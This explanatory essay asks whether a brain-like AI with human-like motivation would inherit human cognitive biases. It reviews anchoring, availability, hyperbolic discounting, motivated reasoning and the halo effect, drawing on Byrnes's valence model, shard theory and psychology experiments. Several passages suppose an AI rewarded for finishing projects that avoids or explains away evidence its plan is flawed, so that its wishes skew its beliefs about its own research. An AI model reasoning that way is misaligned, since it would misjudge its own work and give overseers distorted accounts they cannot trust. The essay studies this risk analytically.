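# Would an AI with Human-Like Motivation Inherit Human Reasoning Biases?

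## What would it mean for an AI to inherit a human reasoning bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement or choice, one that goes in a predictable direction when measured against a stated standard, such as the true answer, the rules of probability or a person's own earlier plans. If a hundred people guess the height of a mountain and nearly all guess low because someone has just mentioned a small hill, their guesses are biased. Guesses that scatter evenly around the true height are inaccurate but unbiased, because the errors are random.

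Psychologists have catalogued many of these errors since the 1970s, almost entirely by testing humans. We don't yet know how much of the catalogue applies to minds in general and how much is specific to human minds. This has some practical importance because some researchers expect future AI to work on the brain's main principles, learning about the world from experience under the direction of a reward system. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has worked out the most detailed version of this idea, calls such an AI brain-like AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and whether one would make human reasoning errors depends on what causes those errors in humans.

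### Four human errors

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a classic experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who got 10 from the wheel and 45 among those who got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

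Many famous psychology results have failed when other teams repeated them, but the basic anchoring effect has held up. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review of the replications posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Many Labs project, an international team of psychologists, gave four estimation problems to about 5,000 people and found the effect clearly. The anchors there were true but unhelpful facts, such as that Chicago has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Results are mixed when the numbers are plainly irrelevant. One well-known experiment found that students would pay more for a bottle of wine or a keyboard if their social security numbers ended in high digits, but two later experiments, in which the researchers rolled dice in front of the participants, found no effect. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* is more positive about pricing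 experiments of this kind, finding the effect generally robust across procedures and populations. Numbers that are only present in the surroundings seem to have very little effect, and FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two failed attempts to reproduce that version. Overall, the evidence for anchoring is strong when people have to think about the number, but weaker than the wheel of fortune experiment suggests when they know the number is random.

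Availability is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked whether each list held more men or more women. Listeners wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. Most people also think that more English words begin with the letter r than have r as their third letter. The reverse is true, but searching memory by first letter is far easier. The same bias appears when people have to construct the examples themselves. Asked how many different committees of two could be formed from ten people, subjects gave a median answer of 70, but for committees of eight they said 20. The right answer is 45 both times, since every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight, but small committees are much easier to picture.

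Nearly everyone values a later reward less than an immediate one, which is not inconsistent in itself. In hyperbolic discounting, however, the discount curve is steep at first and then flattens, so preferences reverse as a reward draws near. Someone who prefers the larger, later benefit in advance switches to the smaller, sooner one when it is close. According to Supermarket News' *The Power of the Waffle*, researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands asked 585 office employees to choose among an apple, a banana, a candy bar and a molasses waffle. About half said they would take fruit, but when the snacks arrived a week later, 27% of that group took the candy bar or the waffle.

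Some of that switching may come from appetite rather than the shape of a discount curve. Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), had people choose snacks a week ahead and found that how hungry they were when choosing affected what they picked. The inconsistency also appears outside the laboratory. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2019), ran field experiments in two home grocery delivery programmes and found a substantial gap between what people chose in advance and what they chose on the spot.

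Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. People usually can't do this simply by deciding to believe something. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of someone who would like to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can search the internet for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. He then comes to believe it sincerely, without further effort. *Motivated Political Reasoning*, a discussion paper from the German research institute WZB, reports experimental evidence that people's moral values causally influence their factual beliefs, which should not happen in a reasoner who adjusts beliefs to the evidence alone.

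These biases are of two rather different kinds. People show anchoring and availability even when they have no stake in the answer, as when they estimate how many words start with r. Hyperbolic discounting and motivated reasoning involve wanting things. So a machine could plausibly have one pair without the other, but understanding why requires some idea of what human-like wanting would look like in a machine.

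### A mind that keeps some thoughts and drops others

A human-like motivational architecture has a learned world model that generates thoughts and plans, and a reward-trained evaluator that determines which are kept. Byrnes's introduction to his *Valence series* (2023) explains most of how this works with everyday examples.

The world model represents how things are and predicts what will happen. It learns from its prediction errors, and nobody has to supply the right answer because it can compare each prediction with what happens next. A child who expects a ball to bounce, but sees it hit the ground with a thud, will expect the thud next time.

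The reward function is the rule that drives learning by scoring what happens. Evolution fixed it in animals, and programmers would write it for an AI. It scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. It is crude, since no gene could contain a circuit for being in debt or for liking soy sauce, concepts that a brain acquires only later, if at all.

A learned evaluator compensates for that crudeness. After long experience of which situations led to which rewards, it can predict how good or bad a thought is before anything has happened. The idea of walking to the shop for candy appeals to a hungry person, even though the walk itself is no fun, because the evaluator has learned that the walk leads to candy.

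Then comes the decision. Suppose the thought "I could open the window" pops up. Byrnes proposes that a single running signal, which he calls valence, determines its fate. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and gets stronger, and the person may well stand up and open the window. If it is negative, the brain throws the thought out and goes looking for another. The signal governs private thinking as much as action: someone working on an equation considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and drops the idea by the same mechanism. (This is also the point at which wanting could leak into believing, since what a person goes on thinking about affects what that person concludes.)

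Byrnes maps these parts onto the brain in *Two subsystems* (2026). The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It contains the world model and the learned evaluator, and its output is useless at first but improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired. It runs innate reflexes and sends the reward signals. On this view, humans and squirrels have broadly similar learning subsystems, and much of the difference in their behavior comes from the steering subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

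In an AI built this way, programmers would write source code containing the learning rules, the network's layout and the reward function, and the system would learn everything it knows. Byrnes stresses in his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that programmers could choose any reward function, and he doesn't expect them to build in human instincts by default. They would probably need to include something like curiosity to get learning started, but they could leave out compassion, guilt and the desire for status, and they could add a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

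"Human-like" here describes how the motivation works and leaves open what it aims at. An AI with such motivation would inherit errors that come from the mechanism for keeping and dropping thoughts. It would have errors that come from a particular human desire, such as the desire to look clever in front of friends, only if programmers copied that desire or the AI acquired a similar one independently.

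The neuroscience here is contested. Byrnes lists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, since they belong to traditions that credit it with considerable innate structure. A sympathetic AI researcher, writing in the magazine Asterisk, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but points to a 2023 study of the mouse brain. The study found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions in a steering subsystem. This supports the proposed division of labour between the cortex and the steering subsystem, but it is not evidence about whether biases follow from that division.

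### Three routes into a machine

An AI could inherit a bias through the way it values things, which we can call the reward route. The obvious candidates are motivated reasoning and hyperbolic discounting. Motivated reasoning could arise if the evaluator assigns a low value to the thought "my plan has a flaw", because the system may then stop looking for flaws. With hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward drops steeply over short delays and then levels off, so a system that values rewards this way will abandon its plans as temptations draw near. Byrnes guesses that an AGI with this design would have at least some motivated reasoning.

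In the computation route, bias comes from limits on time and processing. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order; the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers from left to right and then adjust the result upward by far too little. This explanation doesn't depend on human drives, emotions or brain anatomy, so any machine that had to stop a calculation early and extrapolate from a partial result could make the same mistake.

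For this report, it seems better to define a bias only by the direction of the error, because the cause in humans is often unclear and this definition leaves the cause open to evidence. Some writers define bias more narrowly. Alignment Forum's *Heuristics & Biases*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, reserves "cognitive bias" for errors that come from how our minds are structured and excludes those due to limited computing power.

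The remaining route is data, since an AI that learns from what people have written may learn their errors along with their knowledge. If most people who write about the letter r get it wrong, a system trained to predict human writing does better at its task by getting it wrong too, even if it has no difficulty searching its memory by third letters.

A brain-like AI might be less prone than today's systems to copying biases from human text. Byrnes sharply distinguishes human social learning from the imitation by which language models learn, in which observed text turns directly into behaviour. A person who reads a hundred bad estimates learns that people make bad estimates, but doesn't necessarily start making them. The same would presumably be true of a brain-like AI, though it could still absorb plenty of human error by trusting what it read, as people do.

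### The same error from the same cause

An AI fully inherits a human bias when it makes the same error, in the same direction, from the same cause. The error and its direction are fairly easy to check. An experimenter can show a machine the number 10 or 65, ask it to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and see whether its estimates are higher after 65. The cause is harder to find because the experimenter has to change one suspected cause at a time. If this anchoring effect weakens when the machine has more time to compute, limited computation is a likely cause. If the effect disappears in a system trained on text without anchored human estimates, the original machine was copying those estimates.

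A bias copied from training data is hard to classify as inherited. A model that anchors only because it has read anchored estimates makes the same error as people, in the same direction, but probably through a different mechanism, unless people also pick up the habit from one another. Better data might remove a copied bias but do nothing for one that came from the reward system. A copied bias also tells us little about what an AI trained on different data would do.

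Psychologists also disagree about what causes anchoring in humans, so any verdict that an AI anchors "for the same reason we do" is provisional. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, report no evidence for the one-way adjustment that this explanation assumes. Others think that the anchor brings to mind facts that make it look plausible. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* raises the possibility that people sensibly treat the number in a question as a hint. Anchoring is stronger for quantities people know little about, such as the number of babies born per day, than for more familiar ones, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, which is what we would expect if people were using the number as a hint. If this is right, some anchoring is hardly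 an error, and an AI that did the same would have inherited a reasonable habit that experimenters can exploit.

Today's leading AI models are language models. Developers pretrain them to predict enormous amounts of human text, then train them further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reward. Because they learn so much from human writing, they are a good test of the data route. They test the reward route only in part, because reward shapes them only after they have absorbed a vast record of human thinking, including its errors. They also face limits on computation, though it is hard to tell an error caused by those limits from one the model learned from human text. They provide no test of the full human-like design, in which a fixed reward function and a learned evaluator steer a world model from the start. Evidence about that design has to come from argument, from simpler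 learning systems, and from humans and other animals.

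## Why would wanting things distort what an AI believes?

Byrnes's case that an AI with human-like motivation would be prone to motivated reasoning begins with a situation in which people's desires don't distort their beliefs. Nobody keeps opening an empty wallet all day, expecting each time to find it full of cash. According to *Valence & Beliefs*, this is because prediction errors, rather than reward, train the world model. Someone who looks in the wallet and sees no money comes to believe that there is none, however much he would have liked some.

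But reward does train the part of the mind that decides where a person looks, what he reads, whom he talks to and which thoughts he pursues, and these decisions determine what his world model learns from. A man who reads fifty news stories about violent socialists learns from them in the normal way, but his beliefs end up distorted because he chose which stories to read.

The ability to plan ahead makes this worse. Suppose someone believes a theory and dislikes the idea of doubting it, perhaps because his friends would think less of him or because he would have to rethink a great deal else. He has learned from experience that if he reads a good argument against the theory and tries to understand it, he may start to doubt. So the argument is unappealing before he reads it, just as the walk to the shop is appealing because it leads to candy. Even if he sincerely wants to be open-minded, this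 reluctance still affects what he does.

If programmers rewarded an AI for completing projects, it would have the same reason to avoid the thought "this project is a mistake", even without friends or embarrassment.

### Why people rarely look for flaws in their own plans

Byrnes explains this in more detail using brainstorming. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut is open" in mind while searching for a plausible way to get there. Most of the ideas fail, but the person keeps going because the ending is attractive and its valence adds to that of every thought that contains it. The same kind of search is unpleasant when the ending is unwelcome. A designer who asks how her new widget might fail has to keep "and then the widget will fail" in mind, and that failure would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work.

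Byrnes assumes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a designer's thought "the widget will fail" scores −3 and her curiosity scores +1. The total is −2, so she drops the question. If she has come to take pride in the thought "I always test my plans", which adds 2.5, the total becomes +0.5 and she carries on looking. She could also try to mind failure less, but she would have to mind it much less, because without the pride, halving the −3 still leaves the total at −0.5.

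Organisations sometimes avoid the problem by using a red team, a separate group whose job is to find flaws. "The widget will fail" is good news for its members, so they don't need special virtue to keep searching.

An older experiment, which Seth Herd describes in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, fits this model well. It suggests that people are much better at seeing how a claim could fail when they want it to be false. Dawson and colleagues (2002) used a standard puzzle in which people test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over, and most people neglect the card that could prove the rule wrong. The researchers gave some participants a reason to want the rule to be wrong, for instance because it suggested that they might die early. About 50% of these participants looked for disconfirming evidence properly, compared with about 15% of those without such a reason.

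People sometimes attack unwelcome arguments instead of avoiding them. Herd also reviews a study by Taber and Lodge (2006), who asked people to judge political arguments and then write down every thought they had had. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and most of the extra thinking consisted of attacks. Byrnes's model can explain this, because the conclusion that an argument is wrong can be attractive enough that people search for ways to reach it. An AI could therefore spend a long time on the case against its plan without taking that case seriously.

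Byrnes admits one exception. A parent whose child is late home may imagine an arrest, an injury and a murder in quick succession without wanting any of them. He attributes this to involuntary attention. Anxiety, like an itch, keeps thought on one subject, so when the brain discards one horrible idea, the next is about the same thing. If he is right, anxiety is one way the brain makes people face bad news. An AI built with a copy of the brain's system for valuing thoughts, but without anxiety, might be worse than people at facing bad news.

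### Umbrellas and politics

Most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. According to Byrnes, this is because people who get it wrong soon get wet themselves. After this happens enough times, checking the bag becomes a metacognitive habit, a learned routine for managing one's own thinking. People who are wrong about politics usually face no similar consequence. One vote almost never changes an election, and, as Herd points out, life is easier for people who share their neighbours' beliefs.

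Experiments suggest that high stakes alone don't make people reason well. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify patterns on a screen, such as whether a set of stripes tilted left or right. One pattern was threatening because, if it had appeared, the participant faced a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money within the next few seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the shock or loss, so the best policy was to be accurate. Across four experiments with 1,114 people, average accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones.

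The researchers then varied the bonus for a correct answer, in some experiments by a factor of 200. In the first three experiments the larger bonus didn't reduce the bias, although people said they concentrated harder. It reduced the bias only in the fourth, where participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a picture contained more red or blue dots and could count them. Even then it helped only those who put in more effort and became more accurate. So a reward for being right reduces wishful thinking when people can use the extra effort to get better evidence.

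The effect of feedback doesn't always last either. The abstract of Florian Zimmermann's *The dynamics of motivated beliefs* (2020) reports that good news had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of bad news faded, apparently because people recalled it less well. Incentives for accuracy did reduce the bias in this case. Getting soaked once might not be enough to correct someone's beliefs about the weather, but that kind of feedback recurs.

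If an AI learned in the same way, we should expect its honesty with itself to vary by subject. It would get constant, unambiguous feedback about whether its code runs but very little about whether a ten-year research strategy is sound, so its wishes could more easily distort its beliefs about the strategy.

### The halo effect

Valence can also distort beliefs without any avoidance. Byrnes proposes that the brain senses its own valence much as it senses hunger or the position of the limbs. The world model then uses that signal, along with sights and sounds, to sort things into concepts. Some concepts obviously include a feeling. For example, few people would call an animal a pest if they were fond of it. But feelings often affect concepts that are supposed to be neutral, too. Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is especially likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion,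 because it doesn't seem to belong with other religions.

This contributes to the halo effect, in which people use a general good or bad impression to answer a specific question. Someone who likes Amazon will probably give lower odds that the company is breaking antitrust law than someone who dislikes it, even if neither has looked into the matter. Finucane and colleagues (2000) found a similar pattern in how people judged technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People tended to rate a technology as either safe and useful or dangerous and useless, especially when they were rushed. Reading a short text that raised their estimate of the benefits also tended to lower their estimate of the risks.

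Byrnes accepts these results, which have replicated, but thinks they may partly reflect a misunderstanding. People talk about whether things are good or bad so often that some participants may have taken "how beneficial is this?" to mean "is this good, all things considered?". He also points out that judgments based on the halo effect are often right, since a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tires.

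That is why he doubts that the brain could easily do without it. The main purpose of a world model is to help with decisions, so it makes sense to keep track of the valence of everything. But this makes it hard to think about the world separately from one's feelings about it. An AI that had come to value a particular research method might overrate how accurate, cheap and safe it was, all at once. Reading more widely wouldn't necessarily fix this, since the same feeling would affect how the AI classified what it read.

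### Small biases that may add up

Herd uses neuroscience to reach much the same view as Byrnes. In a reply to the online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, he explains that the brain uses dopamine reward signals to choose movements, through circuits in the basal ganglia. Very similar circuits connect to the prefrontal cortex, and he thinks evolution adapted the system to choose thoughts as well. It is much harder to learn which thoughts lead to reward than which movements do. The brain therefore makes a lot of bad guesses, and in complicated subjects it rarely gets feedback that would correct them.

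Herd's distinctive claim is that the resulting bias compounds. A person forming an opinion on a difficult question has to frame it, then find, judge and later remember evidence. Each step supplies the material for the next, and the bias usually pushes in the same direction each time. In the studies Herd reviews, people choose nearly two items that support their view for every one that opposes it. They rate supporting evidence about 8–16% more highly and remember it up to 10% better, though some studies find no difference in memory or the reverse.

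He turns these figures into factors, includes a guess for framing and a second set of factors for the influence of people one trusts, and multiplies them all together. For a typical thinker, a claim that deserves 50% confidence ends up with 86%. For a scientist who is careful to read both sides but attached to one way of framing the question, it ends up with 69%.

Herd stresses that these are very rough estimates, and there are reasons to think the higher one is too high. Reading twice as many articles on one side doesn't necessarily double the odds a person gives to that side, particularly if the articles repeat each other. The evidence on memory is also weak. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological research, describes the overall memory effect as small and inconsistent. An AI might also have no peers whose opinions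 it cared about. Without the four social factors, Herd's arithmetic takes the typical thinker from 50% to about 70%. The precise number means little, but it seems right that laboratory studies, which usually measure one step at a time, could understate the effect on a long chain of reasoning, and an AI doing research would produce very long chains.

A more serious difficulty is that much of what looks like motivated reasoning may have nothing to do with motivation. People tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. When a partisan dismisses a study that favours the other side, the cause may be desire, or the study may simply contradict the rest of what he believes. A reasoner with no desires would be suspicious of such a study too. Hutmacher and colleagues think both causes probably contribute. They cite an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked people separately whether they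 thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Belief and desire each affected the ratings. The experiments by Engelmann and colleagues are stronger evidence that desire plays a part, because the researchers kept changing which pattern was threatening and participants had no earlier opinion about it.

### Other explanations

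If human motivated reasoning has some other cause, an AI might not share it. The best-known alternative is that self-deception evolved because it helps people persuade others. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) summarises the theory: liars give off signs that they are lying, and others punish them if they are caught. People who believe their own falsehoods don't give off those signs, and they face less punishment. On this account, motivated reasoning is a special human adaptation, and there would be no reason for an AI built from scratch to have it.

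There is good evidence that having to persuade people distorts beliefs. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. The debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. Neither an hour of hearing the other side nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect.

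Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, had Americans read about real ballot propositions and then argue for or against them. Some learned their side before reading and others afterwards. The order shouldn't matter to a rational reader, since everyone ends up with the same facts. But when people learned their side afterwards, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. When people knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%.

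In a companion study, Little and Nunnari told people which party's politicians supported a proposition, either before or after giving them the other information. This time the order made no difference. The result fits poorly with Byrnes's use of politics as a standard example of motivated reasoning, but it doesn't undermine his main argument. He is mostly concerned with how people choose what to read, and in this study the experimenters made that choice for them.

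It is less clear that self-deception helps people persuade others, as the evolutionary theory requires. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* reports that observers overrate people who overrate themselves and underrate people who underrate themselves. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns people's own abilities, not their arguments. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the debating research, Schwardmann still wants to investigate whether greater confidence in a position helps to persuade others.

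The persuasion theory also doesn't explain many ordinary cases. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of someone playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening, who knows he should go to bed but decides that this turn isn't a natural stopping point. He has nobody to persuade, and neither did the participants waiting for electric shocks. In other cases self-deception hurts people socially, as when they invent excuses although an apology would plainly serve them better. Byrnes thinks the persuasion theory is probably true to some extent, which seems reasonable, but it can't be the main explanation for cases like these.

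*Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes instead that people have two systems for evaluating plans. An old, short-sighted one favors whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one considers the long term. The short-sighted system tries out thoughts until it finds one that the long-sighted system accepts, such as "half an hour won't hurt". On this view, motivated reasoning is a recent fault that evolution hasn't had time to fix. If so, an AI with a single evaluator that properly considered the long term might not have the problem.

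This works well for the game but, as one reader objected, less well for people who overestimate their chances in a lottery, because they gain nothing in the short term unless the belief itself is pleasant. In his reply, Byrnes compares motivated reasoning to the human inability to fly. There may never have been a feasible alternative, so we don't need a special explanation of why evolution failed to remove it. One possible test is whether other mammals do it. They should if it comes from a basic learning algorithm, but not if it is a side effect of recent human long-range planning. However, Byrnes says it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a dog is reasoning in a motivated way.

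Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggests in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* that reward shapes parts of the mind that should only track the truth. If unpleasant experiences trained the visual system as they train behaviour, a person who had a bad day after seeing a lion would learn not to see lions, which would get him killed. So vision must be largely protected from this kind of training. But doing taxes is new in evolutionary terms, and the brain may handle it partly with circuits that reward can train. Alexander thinks that even if those circuits did only 5% of the work, they could teach someone not to check whether he is behind on his taxes.

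Alexander's theory and Byrnes's are similar because both treat not checking as a decision. They differ over whether desire can also affect how people interpret evidence already in front of them. Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Some find that people adjust their beliefs more in response to good news than bad. Critics regard that result as a statistical artefact, and others have argued that desires can influence which information people take in and how they process it, but not the final step of updating their beliefs. The pattern experiments seem to favour Alexander, because a briefly flashed image gives people little opportunity to look away. However, when Engelmann and colleagues described the money at stake as a possible gain instead of a possible loss, the bias disappeared and participants became slightly pessimistic, which neither theory obviously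 predicts.

Rigoli's own model offers one way to explain pessimism. It treats a belief as an unconscious decision, in which the mind weighs both how likely a hypothesis is and what it would gain or lose by accepting it. In one of his examples, a person gives a hypothesis only a 20% chance. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the alternative has an expected value of only 2, the person believes the less likely hypothesis.

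The bias in this model depends on how bad each mistake would be, so it can favour unpleasant conclusions. In an experiment that Rigoli cites, people thought a child was more likely to pick a poisonous apple when they knew the father could still put up a fence. An AI that formed beliefs this way would exaggerate some dangers and ignore others, depending on which errors its reward function penalised.

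So only the persuasion theory gives a strong reason to expect that an AI would be free of motivated reasoning, and it explains only some of the motivated reasoning seen in humans. On the other accounts, whether an AI would be free of it depends on how the AI learns and chooses.

### Can an AI do science without directing its own thinking?

Byrnes doesn't think anyone could design the problem away without unacceptably limiting what the AI can do. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he argues that if an AI can apply its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking, choosing what to study and which ideas to pursue, its desires will influence what it learns. It will then be at least somewhat open to motivated reasoning, though he expects a sufficiently smart AI to learn habits that correct for this. He finds it hard to believe that an AI that can't direct its thinking this way will ever do innovative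 science at a human level. He gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, as an example of an AI that can't.

It is very hard to deny that language models have since done innovative work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations.

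Either these systems now direct their own thinking, or an AI can make major discoveries without doing so and the second half of the dilemma is wrong. Alpöge's account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggests that Claude directed a good deal of the work. Alpöge chose the general approach, combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right version of the full problem to apply them to. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. He describes one surprising idea of Claude's, a suggestion about how long a certain chain of mathematical operations should be, and says it had tens of ideas as surprising as that one.

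Byrnes may have something more demanding in mind. In his later post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that a language model that leaves notes for itself in its working text isn't doing "real" continual learning. If directing one's own thinking requires that kind of learning, and today's models lack it, the Riemann proof is a clear counterexample to his claim about science. If it only requires choosing which ideas to pursue and which to abandon, the models probably do it already, and his warning about motivated reasoning should apply to them to the extent that training has given them something like desires.

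The second reading seems more natural, but the mathematical results don't show whether the warning is correct. In mathematics, as in deciding whether to pack an umbrella, mistakes are much more likely to be exposed than in politics. Lean rejects a faulty proof however much anyone wants it to work, so a system with a strong tendency to believe what it wanted could still succeed at mathematics. We would learn more from questions that no computer can check, such as whether a system's own research plan is worth continuing. An AI might also be able to direct its own thinking without much bias if programmers could separate the part that makes plans from the part that looks for faults in them.

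## Could programmers remove such biases in the source code?

The source code of a brain-like AI would probably have no part responsible for wishful thinking that a programmer could delete, because the AI would pick up such biases from experience. By contrast, when a calculator gives wrong answers, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it.

Most of the argument that programmers can't remove biases in the source code comes from Byrnes and another AI safety researcher, Alex Turner.

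1. The biases lie in what the system has learned, such as its concepts and habits of thought.
2. Programmers write only the learning rules, the reward function and the layout of the network.
3. Before training, programmers can't know where in the network a concept will end up or what pattern of activity will represent it.
4. A rule that detects a biased thought and cancels it has to refer to the concepts in that thought.
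5. So programmers can't write such a rule into the source code.

The sunk cost fallacy is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it, as when a man sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. A programmer might want to prevent this with a rule such as "never count past spending as a reason to continue". This would be easy in accounting software, where past spending is stored in a variable that the programmer named. In a trained network, the idea of past spending is a pattern spread across a great many numbers that were random before training, so the rule would have no such variable to refer to.

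### Evolution had the same problem

Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, arrived at this argument in 2022 by thinking about genes. Suppose someone wants an AI to value trees and plans to give it a function that counts the trees in its world model. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree, but until it does, nobody can write the code that finds this concept. Turner thinks the human genome is in much the same position. The world model is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out random, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death.

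By the same reasoning, genes can't specify a circuit that detects a sunk cost. They also can't specify one that detects when a decision involves probabilities and then produces the framing effect, in which people's choices change with the wording of the options. Turner admits he used to imagine genes influencing biases in roughly this way.

Genes can build circuits that respond to signals from predictable places. For example, the nerve cells that carry information from the eye are in much the same position in everyone, so a circuit for recognising cute faces could attach to them and trigger a reward. Turner accepts this but rejects the idea that abstract concepts also form in predictable places. In people born blind, brain areas take on very different functions, so a circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person would not detect it, yet blind people care about others.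 One reader found this argument less decisive than Turner did, because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain's physical layout relates to its computations.

According to Turner, at least one of three things must be true: evolution found a way for genes to reach learned concepts that programmers could copy, it found a way that they can't copy, or genes can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter. He strongly favours the last. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because Konrad Lorenz had considered chicks' pecking innate, but research by Kuo traced it back to movements that chicks make before they hatch.

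If Turner is right, the sunk cost fallacy comes from fairly simple machinery plus a lot of learning, not from a circuit that evolution hardwired. Programmers therefore couldn't prevent it by leaving out a circuit, and an AI with similar machinery might develop it even though nobody put it there.

Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope is more optimistic about this. Most people care about their families even though, on Turner's account, no gene can refer to the concept of a family. Evolution must have produced this concern indirectly, and Pope expects programmers to be able to use similar methods.

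### Are biases a by-product of learning from reward?

If genes don't specify biases, something else must explain why so many people share them. Turner and Pope look for the answer in shard theory, their account of how people come to have values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions, which Pope and Turner call shards. Rewarding events create shards, and particular situations activate them. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends and amuse them.

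Pope suspects that many biases arise in the same general way. He expects there to be an explanation that specifically predicts the sunk cost fallacy and the framing effect as regular results of how humans learn, but he hasn't given one.

Such an explanation is easy to imagine for sunk costs. Finishing things usually brings some reward, such as a meal to eat or a teacher's praise for an essay. A child could therefore acquire an influence in favour of carrying on, which half-finished work activates. Since the influence grew out of cases where finishing was worthwhile, it might also operate when a project has become hopeless. An AI whose programmers rewarded it for completing projects could pick up the same tendency. This is only a guess, though, and one could probably invent an equally plausible story for a bias that people don't have.

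Another reader thought instead that framing and anchoring were straightforward consequences of the shortcuts any computer, biological or otherwise, would need to model the world. Turner replied that limited computing power could explain a vast range of behaviour, so it doesn't explain why people make these particular mistakes. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that biases are by-products of learning. Neither explanation is much use until someone uses it to predict a specific error. It's also possible that each explanation is right about different biases.

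*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on LessWrong, goes further than Turner and Pope. It presents the brain as a general learning system with very little built in besides the learning machinery, a reward system and some simple circuits. On this view, most cognitive biases "dissolve, or become learning biases". A person would reason badly about probability because he hadn't had the time, energy or motivation to learn a better method, not because he had a defective probability module.

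The essay's best evidence is a 2000 study in which Sharma and colleagues rewired young ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed the features of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not quite as well as normal ferrets. Similarly, some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely with cortex that sighted people use for vision.

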